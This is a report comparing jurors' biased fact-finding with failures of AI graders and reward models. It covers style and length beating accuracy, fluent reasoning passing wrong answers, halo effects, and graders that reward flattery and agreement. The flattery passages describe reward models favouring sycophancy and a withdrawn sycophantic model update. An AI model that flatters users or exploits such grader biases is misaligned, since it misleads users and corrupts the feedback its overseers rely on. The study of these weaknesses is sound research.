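A final experiment changed what participants wanted. Some read that cheats had been getting ahead at the expense of honest students and damaging the university's reputation, and 59% of them found Debbie guilty, compared with 43% of those who read a more balanced account. A third group read that the university had been punishing innocent students, and 39% of them found her guilty. But that story had not made them any keener for Debbie to win, so we can learn little about motivation from their result.

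Simon, Stenstrom and Read also built a small computer model of how sympathy could affect people's judgments of the facts. Each fact, feeling and possible verdict has a level of activation. Items that fit together raise each other's levels, and items that conflict lower them. The brother's death activates sympathy, which activates "did not cheat". That verdict then activates the facts suggesting innocence, which strengthen the verdict further. Once the levels stopped changing, "did not cheat" was at 0.72, compared with 0.45 for "cheated". The facts suggesting innocence were at 0.55, compared with 0.47 for those suggesting guilt.

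Across eight measures, changes in the model correlated at 0.68 with changes in people's answers. That makes the mechanism plausible, but the researchers chose the model's connections to match their theory, so a good fit is only modest support for it.

Political sympathies can have a similar effect. In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the same video of a demonstration but told them different things about its cause. Whether the protesters had blocked or threatened anyone was a question of fact, but viewers' answers depended on both their own values and what they thought the protest was about.

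### Severe injuries and bad outcomes

In an ordinary negligence case, liability depends on what the defendant did, while the severity of the injury matters only for damages. Bornstein (1998), in *From Compassion to Compensation*, gave mock jurors a personal-injury case and varied how badly the plaintiff was hurt. The evidence about liability stayed the same, but plaintiffs with worse injuries were more likely to win. Severity made a difference only when it led people to feel warmer towards the plaintiff or colder towards the defendant, which suggests that feelings about the parties explain the effect.

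A larger study, *Effects of Injury Severity on Jury Negligence Decisions* (Greene, Johns and Bowman, 1999), found a more limited influence. In it, 417 adults eligible for jury service formed 64 small juries and decided a case about a truck accident. The defendant's conduct mattered most to their negligence decisions, and the severity of the injury mattered less.

Irrelevant evidence can also affect damages. Greene (2009), in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*, reports that mock jurors considered the defendant's bad conduct when deciding how much compensation the plaintiff needed. In the stair example, a landlord who laughed at the tenant's complaints might have to pay more for the same broken hip than one who didn't.

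Jurors also know that something went wrong, which the defendant didn't know when acting. This can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable after learning that it happened. Matt Groebe, writing in The Jury Expert, describes an experiment by Reid Hastie and colleagues about a railway that had been ordered to stop running trains. Some participants decided in advance whether it should be allowed to continue. Others learned that it had continued and that a train had crashed and spilled toxic chemicals. In the first group, 33% said the railway should not operate. In the second, 67% called the railway's decision to continue negligent.

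Those percentages are not quite comparable, because someone might think a company should stop without thinking it negligent to carry on. The groups' estimates of the chance of an accident can be compared more directly. They averaged 34% among people looking ahead and 59% among people who knew about the crash.

Groebe's own experiment with college students had a different result. Participants considered whether a town should employ a bridge operator in winter to prevent flooding. Of those who decided without knowing whether a flood would happen, 41% would have required one. Among those who read about a flood and the full damage it did to a bakery, 95% held the town liable for not having one. But the groups did not differ significantly in their estimates of how likely a preventable flood was.

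In the railway case, knowing the outcome changed a factual estimate, so the error would have appeared in a jury's written findings. In the flood case, people may have estimated the risk similarly but then held the town to a stricter standard. Their findings of fact could look sound even though the verdict was biased.

Jurors can also fill in missing details. In a second experiment, Groebe gave everyone a transcript that left out the extent of the damage. People who first read about a minor flood and imagined the most likely damage found the town liable 52% of the time. People who read about a disastrous flood and imagined the most severe damage found it liable 76% of the time. This could limit what courts gain by splitting trials to keep such details from jurors.

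### Findings that fit the wanted result

A juror may also adjust a finding because of its legal consequences. Many American states deny any compensation to a plaintiff who was more than half to blame. Suppose jurors think that the tenant was 55% at fault for running down the stairs, but that the landlord should still pay something. They can make the landlord liable for part of the damages by writing "50%" instead.

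*When Juries Fail to Comply with the Law* (Sommer, Horowitz and Bourgeois, 2001) reports a mock civil trial in which the legal rule barred an award that seemed fair. Some jurors skewed their findings on negligence so that they could award damages. The same effect appeared in a second experiment, where jurors deliberated in groups. Jurors giving a special verdict can still aim for a particular outcome if they can guess how the judge will use their answers.

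A preferred outcome can also change how people interpret the law. *Diverging Decisions* (2025) summarises a 2015 study by Avani Mehta Sood in which participants acted as judges and decided whether a court could use evidence that the police had obtained illegally. They were more likely to allow it when the crime was more serious.

Some of these people may have deliberately understated the tenant's fault, while others may have persuaded themselves that the tenant was only half to blame, but a verdict form would show "50%" in either case.

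### Jurors rarely notice the effect

Lawyers often ask potential jurors whether something they have read or experienced will affect their judgment. In *The Case for Scientific Jury Experiments*, Chao, Robertson and Yokum describe a study that casts doubt on the answers. About 1,000 mock jurors decided the same medical malpractice case, and half of them first read an article highly prejudicial to the doctor. About nine in ten of these readers said the article would not affect their verdict, but they were more than twice as likely to find against the doctor as jurors who had not read it.

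The one in ten who admitted a possible effect probably can't account for an increase that large. If 20% of jurors would have found against the doctor anyway, doubling that share means the article changed the verdicts of at least another 20%, many of whom must have said it would not. Chao and colleagues offer such experiments to trial lawyers, so they have a commercial reason to stress the limits of asking people directly, but random assignment makes the basic comparison strong.

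The failure may occur partly because people forget what they used to think. Simon and colleagues report that participants in an earlier version of the libel study had difficulty recalling how they had rated the arguments before deciding. A juror who can't remember finding the alibi fairly convincing can't notice that it has become less so. Asking jurors to explain themselves afterwards would not help much, because they would sincerely describe the evidence as they see it by then.

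### Strong evidence and agreement with judges

Jurors still use the evidence. In the truck study, the defendant's conduct mattered more than the injury, as the law requires. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of real and mock juries that deliberated. Across this kind of research, the strength of the evidence is generally the best predictor of the verdict.

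For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided the criminal cases that juries had just heard. The judges agreed with the juries in roughly three-quarters of the cases. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found about the same level of agreement in 2005, but judges were more willing than juries to convict when the evidence was of middling strength. Preferences have the most room to affect findings in these close cases, although judges and juries may simply have different ideas of reasonable doubt.

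Agreement between judge and jury is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that either is right, because both hear the same witnesses and may feel the same pity. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) found that judges' feelings about the parties affect their rulings too.

Trial statistics also suggest that sympathy doesn't usually win cases. Greene cites figures for 2001 civil trials, most of them decided by juries, in the 75 most populous American counties. Plaintiffs won about half overall. They won 61% of car accident cases, with a median award of $16,000, but only 27% of medical malpractice cases, with a median award of $422,000. The larger awards suggest that malpractice plaintiffs had much worse injuries. Their lower win rate doesn't rule out an effect of severity, because medical negligence is harder to prove, but it does show that severe injuries are often not enough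 to win a case.

### How far the experiments apply to real trials

The effects are probably smaller in court than in these experiments. The researchers deliberately wrote ambiguous cases, which is why the libel verdicts split almost evenly, and clearer evidence would leave less room for interpretation. Most participants read short summaries and decided alone, and their verdicts didn't send anyone to prison or cost anyone money. Real jurors deliberate, and another juror can point out that the alibi still holds up. *Diverging Decisions* cites research suggesting that deliberating juries perform well by many measures.

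Other features suggest that the effect could be larger in real trials. The prospective jurors at the Wisconsin courthouse distorted evidence more than the students did, so studies of students may understate the problem. Deliberation did not remove the skewed findings in Sommer and colleagues' second experiment. Lawyers also settle or drop many disputes before trial, and the cases that remain may be unusually close. Reading a paragraph about a stranger's brother is also a weaker stimulus than spending days in a room with an injured plaintiff. The paragraph raised average sympathy for Debbie only from 4.11 to 4.46 on a seven-point scale.

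The results also do not always replicate. *Can Explicit Instructions Reduce Expressions of Implicit Bias* tested a special jury instruction meant to reduce bias, but its mock jurors did not show the pattern of bias that earlier studies had reported, so there was little bias for the instruction to correct.

The direction of the effects is therefore better established than their size. Separate research groups, using different cases and kinds of participants, have found that preferences and known outcomes can change findings of fact. But the 95% liability rate in the flood study came from college students reading a transcript, which is no basis for expecting a similar rate from twelve jurors who have heard both sides and argued about the evidence.

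## How model graders get facts wrong, and how that compares with jurors

Model graders also let irrelevant features of an answer affect whether they accept it as true. A grader that prefers the warm reply with the wrong eviction deadline behaves somewhat like a juror whose pity for a plaintiff changes what he or she believes about the stair. But the causes may be quite different, since the juror wants one side to win and the grader may only have learned that warm, well-organised replies tend to get high scores.

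Researchers test graders much as psychologists test mock jurors. They change one feature that should not matter and see whether the verdict moves.

### Style and length can outweigh accuracy

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether graders put accuracy ahead of style. Each item contains a question, a correct answer and an incorrect one. Both answers usually come from the same model, GPT-4o, so a grader can't succeed only by recognising the work of a stronger model. For factual chat questions, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to insert errors into correct answers. Human annotators then confirmed that the correct answers were right and that the others contained errors.

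The researchers produced every answer in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect version gives nine comparisons, which fall into three groups:

- In easy pairs, the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- In normal pairs, both answers have the same style.
- In hard pairs, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

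The tenant's two replies would make a hard pair. The answers in such a pair can differ greatly in length. In the factual chat questions, the short correct answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the detailed incorrect ones average more than 400.

In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score by 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

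Liu, Yao and colleagues found that even a leading reward model, Skywork-Reward, chose the right answer in 46.6% of pairs when style favoured the wrong one, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Early in 2025, Peng and colleagues tested several graders on the factual chat questions alone and found much worse results.

| Grader | Correct choices when styles match | Correct choices when the wrong answer is more elaborate |
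|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 reward model, 7B | 72.6% | 19.9% |
| INF-ORM reward model, 70B | 77.5% | 25.1% |
| InternLM2 reward model, 20B | 74.4% | 26.1% |
| Skywork reward model, 8B | 78.0% | 31.8% |
| ArmoRM reward model, 8B | 76.7% | 34.6% |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 82.7% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o as LLM judge | 71.4% | 27.9% |
| o3-mini as LLM judge | 76.0% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 as LLM judge | 83.7% | 50.1% |

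The middle column shows that these graders could usually pick the correct answer when both answers had the same style, so ignorance of the facts can't explain most of their failures on the hard pairs. They could detect the error to some extent but gave more weight to length and formatting. The 70B model (70 billion parameters) did worse than two of the 8B models, so size alone didn't help. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did best, but no better than chance.

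Some preference for detail is reasonable, because a long answer with one mistake may contain more useful information than a short correct one. This reason does not apply when the answer's central claim is wrong, as in the Schrödinger example or the tenant's case.

More recent scores are higher, though still poor. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on the hard pairs. The models scored between 44.6% and 60.0%, and averaged 52.5%. They are small and most are about two years old, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest graders of late 2026.

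The higher average also doesn't show that graders have improved. The 7B InternLM2 model scored 58.3% in this test but only 19.9% on Peng and colleagues' factual chat questions. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) says the official scoring method averages chat, code, mathematics and safety, so better results in the other three areas can hide a very poor one in factual chat. That is probably what happened here.

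### Stable verdicts that miss a changed claim

Answer length may have less influence on newer LLM judges. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) cites a 2026 audit of 21 LLM judges and about 541,000 judgments that found a negligible preference for longer answers. But a grader that ignores length can still miss that an answer has become false.

Chen and colleagues tested seven LLM judges for this second failure by asking them whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits to the text changed only its wording or format, so the verdict should have stayed the same, while others changed what the text claimed, so the verdict should have changed. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict.

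The researchers asked each LLM judge for a graded score, then set the pass/fail cutoff themselves so that verdicts rarely changed when only the wording did. At that cutoff, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the superficial edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. A looser cutoff would catch more of the real changes, but verdicts would also change more often when nothing important had changed.

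All seven LLM judges were less sensitive to changes that made a claim more certain than to changes that made it broader, by an average of 12.1 percentage points. For example, if a study finds that a method "may improve flood forecasts in one river basin", deleting "may" makes the claim more certain, while changing "one river basin" to "all river basins" makes it broader. A grader with this weakness could treat "you may have 30 days" and "you definitely have 30 days" as nearly the same advice.

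### Fluent reasoning makes wrong answers pass

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Showing this reasoning to a grader might help it find mistakes, but might also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested both possibilities. One model answered general-knowledge questions, and LLM judges had to state whether they were certain that each answer was correct. The judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning behind it.

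Graders were much more likely to pass incorrect answers from DeepSeek-V3.1, a strong model, when they also saw its reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 53.6% of the 500 questions incorrectly. GPT-4o passed about 17% of those incorrect answers without the reasoning and about 87% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from about 12% to 63%. In most of these cases, both graders withheld approval from the answer alone but accepted it when it came with a well-written argument.

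Reasoning from a small, weaker model, Qwen3-8B, had a different effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about 29% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers without the reasoning and only 8% with it, while GPT-4o's results barely changed. But when Qwen3-8B was the judge, seeing the reasoning raised the share of wrong answers it passed from about 50% to 86%. So whether reasoning helps or misleads a grader depends on whether the grader can find the flaws in it.

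One of the questions was who the girl is in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns". The model wrongly placed the song on an earlier album, then reasoned its way to the name Amanda Kessel. The correct answer is Lisa Stelly. Each step sounded plausible given the one before it, but none was evidence for the name.

Tu and colleagues then added four true but irrelevant sentences to the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were correct. When the sentences came at the start, the share that GPT-4o passed fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, so it must have rejected more than half of the correct answers. When they came at the end, the share fell only to 39.2%. Replacing all four with false statements did not consistently lower it further. GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers depended partly on how smoothly the argument read.

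This resembles coherence-based reasoning in jurors. But Tu and colleagues measured only final verdicts, so their results don't show whether a grader's emerging verdict also changes how it weighs earlier evidence. They told the LLM judges to answer without any reasoning of their own, and a grader that first worked out its own answer might be harder to persuade.

### Flattery and prestige

A tenant who is mistaken might write, "I'm fairly sure I have 30 days. Is that right?" A reply that agrees will probably please the tenant more than a correction. If people reward agreement when they compare answers, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward it too.

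Liu, Miao and colleagues list agreement with the user among the features that reward models can favour over correctness, along with length, formatting and a confident tone. They adjusted a reward model to depend less on these features, then used the original and adjusted versions to choose between answers and to train two small language models. The adjusted version led to less flattery and padding, while another model, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the overall quality of the answers about the same. Only the reward model changed, unlike in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, so this suggests that the original version had been rewarding flattery that added nothing to quality. The evidence would be stronger if people had rated the answers, since an LLM judge may also rate flattering answers too highly.

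Prestige can sway graders as well. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which information about an answer's author changed LLM judges' verdicts. Such information can be relevant. If a grader can't check a medical claim, knowing that a cardiologist wrote it is some evidence that it's true. But it's a mistake to give an expert credit for a false claim that the grader can check, such as a wrong figure for the tenant's 10-day deadline.

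### Halo effects in essay scoring

A teacher who is impressed by an essay's vocabulary may mark its grammar and argument too generously, which is called a halo effect. Correlated scores alone can't prove this, so researchers try to remove the correlation that real ability would produce. They use a statistical model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the difficulty of the criterion and the strictness of the rater, then look at the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted scores. If essays that get unexpectedly high marks for grammar from a rater also tend to get unexpectedly high marks from that rater for everything else, the residuals are correlated, which is a sign of halo.

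*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) used this method to audit 12 LLM judges from four providers. In the first comparison, the judges seemed to have more halo than trained human raters. Their residuals had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.15 for the humans.

However, the two groups scored different essays. The LLM judges' figure came from 977 Portuguese essays, scored on the five criteria of Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The human figure came from two sets of English essays with different criteria, and it averaged very different results. Correlations were between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. The gap between people and models could therefore have come from differences in the essays and criteria.

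Sunkavalli then had LLM judges score the same English essays on the same criteria as the human raters. This check covered 11 of the 12 models because one was no longer available.

| Essay set | Range for LLM judges | Median for LLM judges | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The result had reversed. No LLM judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone human on either set, and most showed a weaker effect than both humans.

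The human raters' correlations also changed, even though their scores had not. They were between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed the human raters alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when he analysed them together with the LLM judges. This is probably because the statistical model estimates an essay's quality from all its scores. With only two human raters, their overall impressions count as part of the essay's quality. With 11 LLM judges added, the estimate mostly reflects the LLM judges' scores, so a person whose overall impression of an essay is more favourable than those scores now appears to overrate it on every criterion.

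If that explanation is right, the second comparison may be unfair to the humans. Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved. He acknowledges that he ran the check only after seeing the first result, and might not have run it if that result had been different. The audit is good evidence that LLM judges don't have an unusually large halo effect, but it doesn't show that theirs is smaller than people's.

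It also doesn't show that halo is harmless. Halo was present in both groups, and scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved it in a test of six cheaper models. Chehbouni and colleagues cite another possible reason for overlapping scores, which is that LLM judges often follow their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in their instructions. If a model takes "accuracy" to include clear writing, its accuracy and clarity scores will rise together even without a halo effect.

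Strictness varied far more between LLM judges than between human raters. On the Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient LLM judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 points below. On the English essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the spread among the LLM judges was 15% to 33%. A fixed pass mark would therefore produce very different results depending on the model, even if every model ranked the answers in a similar order.

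### A war-crimes appeal decided by judges, students and models

The most direct comparison between people and models comes from an experiment on legal decisions. Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges an appeal based on a real case before the UN war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They later repeated the experiment with 91 law students. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to GPT-4o and several other models.

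A trial court had convicted the defendant, a senior military officer, of aiding and abetting atrocities committed by an allied army he had supplied. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors also had to prove "specific direction", meaning that he had aimed his help at the crimes and not just at the war effort. The judges had to affirm or reverse the conviction.

Spamann and Klöhn varied the defendant and the precedent. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, who showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. The precedent was an earlier decision by the tribunal's appeals chamber. In one version, the chamber had ruled that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported affirming the conviction. In the other, it had ruled that specific direction was required, which supported reversing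 it. The precedent was legally relevant, but the defendant's later behaviour was not supposed to matter.

GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group affirmed the conviction. Some of the percentages are calculated from the differences and regression results that Posner and Saran report.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | Federal judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
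|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Affirming | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | Affirming | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Overall, the federal judges affirmed 56% of the convictions of the sympathetic defendant and 93% of those of the unsympathetic one, and they did not measurably follow the precedent. GPT-4o, by contrast, affirmed 98% of the time when the precedent supported affirming and 76% when it supported reversing, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The students also followed the precedent and ignored sympathy for the defendant.

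The result for the federal judges is fragile because 31 people were spread across four versions, so each percentage in their column rests on only about eight decisions. Almost the whole effect of sympathy comes from the first two rows, since the gap in the last two is five points. The judges also affirmed the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the precedent went against it than when the precedent supported it, which makes little sense on any theory and may be chance. GPT-4o's 100 decisions look more reliable, but they are repeated runs of one model and can't show how models in general behave.

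GPT-4o had a different weakness, in that it still affirmed about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent pointed the other way. Appeal courts affirm most decisions, and Posner and Saran suggest that the model may have picked up this pattern from legal texts. When they asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to affirm in every version of the case. A juror who assumed that most defendants are guilty would make a similar mistake.

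Neither the federal judges nor GPT-4o mentioned sympathy when explaining their decisions. GPT-4o's explanation matched its behaviour, but the judges gave ordinary legal reasons even though sympathy seems to have mattered most. This fits the evidence that jurors rarely notice such influences.

### What happened with other prompts and newer models

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the federal judges. When they told it to take sympathy into account, it acknowledged the defendant's good works but dismissed them as irrelevant. When they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, the defendant's character began to affect its decisions. They report that it became more likely to agree with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the reverse of what the judges did, and it still didn't mention sympathy in its reasons.

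They also tested six other models, running each at two randomness settings, and reran GPT-4o at two more. In 12 of these 14 runs, the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The two exceptions were the GPT-4.1 runs.

The results for sympathy were less consistent. Four of the newer models could read every document in full, which gave eight runs. Sympathy helped the defendant in three runs, hurt him in one and had no significant effect in four. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model tested, showed no effect in either run, while Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant in both. GPT-4.1 favoured him at one setting and tended to decide against the precedent at the other. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that models in general ignore sympathy.

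The documents did not all fit in a single GPT-4o prompt, so the model worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. Posner and Saran suspect that the summaries removed subtle cues about the defendant's character. That is doubtful, because they also report that those cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. The differences in results may instead come from the models themselves.

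A second case gave a different result for the human judges. In an experiment by Klerman and Spamann, 61 judges decided which state's law governed the damages after a car accident, and neither the legal rule nor sympathy detectably influenced them. When Posner and Saran gave that case to models, most followed the legal rule and ignored sympathy. Across both cases, the models seem to follow the law more consistently than the judges follow their feelings.

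Posner and Saran do not think this makes GPT-4o the better judge. If it did, they argue, law students would be better judges than experienced professionals. They add that judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid a bad result, which can be a strength. The argument is weaker for a model grader, since a developer usually wants it to apply the rubric as written.

The experiment has a more basic limit for this report's question, because everyone worked from an agreed statement of facts and the dispute was about what the law required. The results show that sympathy can affect how people apply a rule and that some models resist it, but not whether a model would resist it when deciding what happened.

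### Similar errors with different causes

Graders can make these errors without a motive such as a juror's pity for one party. When trained on people's choices, they can learn to treat length, formatting or agreement as signs of quality.

Chen and colleagues found direct evidence of such patterns by training simple classifiers to predict, from surface features alone, which of two answers people had preferred. On MT-Bench, these classifiers matched 67.4% of the human votes, although they could not check whether an answer was true. Some of those votes may reflect the voters' halo effects. If so, a grader trained on similar data would show the same bias, but from a different cause.

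The adjustment that Liu, Miao and colleagues made to reward models provides a more causal test. In the last step of the models they studied, the score is a weighted sum of numbers that represent the answer, $r = w^\top h + b$, where $h$ is the list of numbers, $w$ the weights and $b$ a constant. The researchers found a direction $C$ in those numbers that tracked a feature such as length, then reduced the weights along it:

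$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the score doesn't change, and with $\lambda = 1$ it no longer depends on that direction. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.) Combining several such edits raised the average score on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 52.5% to 60.8%. The edits added no new facts to the reward models, so at least some of the errors must have come from the weight the models gave to surface features. The errors that remain, on about 39% of the hard pairs, could come from other biases or from missing knowledge.

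Vague instructions can make the problem worse. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, warn that when a criterion is poorly defined, a model may judge by surface cues such as fluency or promotional language instead. A developer can fix this by defining the criterion more clearly, but clearer instructions would do little for a juror who already understands the question and wants a certain answer.

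Models can also imitate motivated reasoning when a prompt gives them a side. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had models summarise 200 Swiss court decisions in the role of a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one of the parties. Another model rated each summary for bias from 0 to 10, based on what it left out. Summaries written as a judge averaged about 6.5, and those written as a lawyer for a party scored slightly higher, by about half a point. The models playing lawyers were following instructions, since their prompts told them to look for arguments that helped their client, whereas jurors take sides even after a court tells them to be impartial. Even so, a developer shouldn't give a fact checker a role with an interest in the outcome.

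The table matches the juror biases to the most similar failures in graders. The causes given for the graders' failures are the most plausible ones, but most are unproven.

| Bias in jurors and other people | Nearest failure in graders | How close the likeness is |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy for a party changes what people believe happened | A polished or long answer beats a more accurate one | Behaviour only. People respond to a feeling, while graders have probably learned that style goes with high scores. |
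| Evidence seems stronger when it fits a coherent story | Fluent reasoning makes a wrong answer pass | Possibly closer, since both treat coherence as a sign of truth. Nobody has shown that a grader's emerging verdict reshapes the earlier evidence. |
| Early evidence colours what comes later | Irrelevant sentences do more damage at the start of the reasoning than at the end | Behaviour only. The grader test did not measure whether a leading verdict distorted later evidence. |
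| Political values affect what people see in a video | A grader rewards agreement with the user's stated view | Behaviour only. Viewers defend their own values, while a grader has probably learned that people like agreement. |
| One overall impression affects several ratings | One overall impression affects several scores | The closest match, because people and models scored the same essays on the same criteria. The causes may still differ. |
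| People want one side to win and read the facts accordingly | A model in a lawyer's role selects facts that suit the client | Behaviour only. The model is following its prompt. |
| Jurors adjust a finding to get the legal result they want | A grader changes its verdict when told what the verdict will cause | Uncertain. The grader might be pursuing a result or reacting to the wording of the prompt. |
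| People don't notice or report what influenced them | Written reasons leave out a factor that changed the verdict | Behaviour only. People may forget their earlier views, while a model may produce standard legal reasons whatever drove its choice. |

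## Whether answering factual questions first changes the verdict

Making jurors and model graders settle the facts before they decide anything else might stop a preferred outcome from distorting what jurors believe, and a polished style from doing something similar to graders. Psychologists and lawyers have tested versions of this remedy on mock jurors and real judges, using special verdicts, written reasons and split trials. These procedures often change who wins, usually in the defendant's favour. It is much less clear that they make verdicts more accurate, and the evidence is weakest for simply changing the order in which one person answers the questions.

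### Early tests of verdict forms

Lawyers argued about special verdicts for decades when there were very few experiments on them. Greene and Bornstein (2000), in *Precious Little Guidance*, found only three studies of their effects. In one, from 1990, Wiggins and Breckler showed mock jurors a video of a defamation trial. Some jurors gave a general verdict. Others answered factual questions, such as whether the defendant had made a defamatory statement and whether it had injured the plaintiff. The two groups made similar decisions on liability, but the jurors who answered the questions awarded more compensation.

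Greene and Bornstein suggest that working through one question after another made the plaintiff's losses seem to deserve more money. In the second study, which used a medical malpractice case, Zickafoose and Bornstein had some mock jurors set a total award and then divide it between lost income, pain and other losses, while others set an amount for each loss before giving a total. The totals did not differ, which casts some doubt on Greene and Bornstein's explanation and shows that breaking a decision into smaller steps does not always raise awards.

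In the third study, Schmidt and Diamond tested verdict forms in a product liability case. Jurors given a general verdict form were nearly twice as likely to favour the plaintiff as jurors given a special one.

Theory doesn't settle which result to expect. Extra questions give a plaintiff more chances to lose, but they can also help a plaintiff with a mediocre case. Suppose jurors in the broken-stair trial think that four points are independent and each is 70% likely. If they consider the points one at a time, they should answer all four in the tenant's favour, because each is more likely than not. If they considered whether all four were true, the chance would be only about 24%, and they should find for the landlord.

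### Four ways to decide one defamation case

For *Diverging Decisions*, Kayla Burd and colleagues adapted Wiggins and Breckler's case. A maid loses her job after her employer implies that she stole an expensive piece of jewellery, which later turns up in his home. She sues because he repeated the accusation to a country club where she had applied for work. In the first experiment, 267 mock jurors read a summary online and decided alone. The researchers assigned each of them at random to one of four procedures:

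- a general verdict
- a special verdict with four yes-or-no questions, and no overall decision
- a general verdict after writing down the support for each side
- a general verdict before writing down the support for each side

The first three questions in the special verdict were whether the plaintiff had proved that the employer made a defamatory statement, that the statement injured her, and that he acted with malice or reckless disregard. The fourth was whether the employer had proved that the statement was true. He was liable only if a juror answered yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth.

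Of the 71 jurors with the special verdict, 27 (38%) gave that combination. Across the other three groups, about 76% found for the plaintiff. In the researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for jurors' emotions and their impressions of the parties and their cases, the odds of a plaintiff's win were about 13 times as high with a general verdict as with a special one. The raw totals, with the other three groups combined, give a smaller but still large odds ratio of about 5.

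Writing reasons had much less effect than the special verdict. The odds of a plaintiff's win were about 12 times as high as under the special verdict when jurors wrote reasons after a general verdict, and about 5 times as high when they wrote them first. Burd and colleagues treat all three kinds of general verdict as comparable. The lower figure for reasons written first could hint that order had some effect, but the estimates are imprecise and the difference may be due to chance.

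The special verdict changed the result without noticeably changing what jurors thought of the evidence. Jurors in all four groups had similar impressions of the parties and of the strength of each side's case, and they were about equally confident. This points to a simpler explanation than the factual questions making jurors more careful. A juror who found the maid's case fairly convincing could find for her with one general verdict, but had to answer four questions in her favor on the special form.

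Burd and colleagues think jurors probably didn't realise how their answers would affect the verdict, which would have made it hard to aim for a result. But they didn't ask the jurors, and the form said to award damages if they gave the winning combination of answers, so at least some could have worked it out. Wiggins and Breckler had argued that special verdicts are more likely to favour one side when jurors don't know the legal consequences of their answers. If the jurors in their own 1990 study did know, that could explain why the form made no difference to liability. Their case also involved two defamation claims, and they thought the emphasis on several claims might have hurt the defendant about as much as the extra questions hurt the plaintiff.

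The experiment also can't show whether special verdicts remove racial bias, although the researchers designed it partly to test this. Half the jurors read about a plaintiff called Latoya Jackson and half about one called Jennifer Becker. The name had no detectable effect on verdicts or damages, so there was no detectable bias to reduce. Many jurors may never have noticed the plaintiff's race, since 44% failed a later question about it.

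The case also had no agreed correct answer. The researchers describe it as ambiguous and say that jurors might be expected to split about evenly. They worry that special verdicts were unfair to the plaintiff by that standard, but 38% is closer to an even split than 76%. An even split is also a poor test of accuracy, since a close case can still have a right answer.

### Juries that deliberated

The second experiment was more realistic. Small groups of jurors listened to a mock trial of about 75 minutes, with witnesses and lawyers' speeches, and then deliberated over Zoom. The final sample, after exclusions, was 220 jurors in 49 juries. Some juries gave a general verdict, while the others answered the same four questions and wrote down their evidence and reasons for each answer, much as Spanish juries do.

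| Result | Juries with a general verdict | Juries with a special verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Liable | 5 | 2 |
| Not liable | 9 | 25 |
| No agreement | 8 | Not possible |
| Total | 22 | 27 |

Before deliberating, 43% of jurors in the general-verdict group and 48% in the special-verdict group thought the employer was not liable. After deliberating, 41% of general-verdict juries and 93% of special-verdict juries found him not liable.

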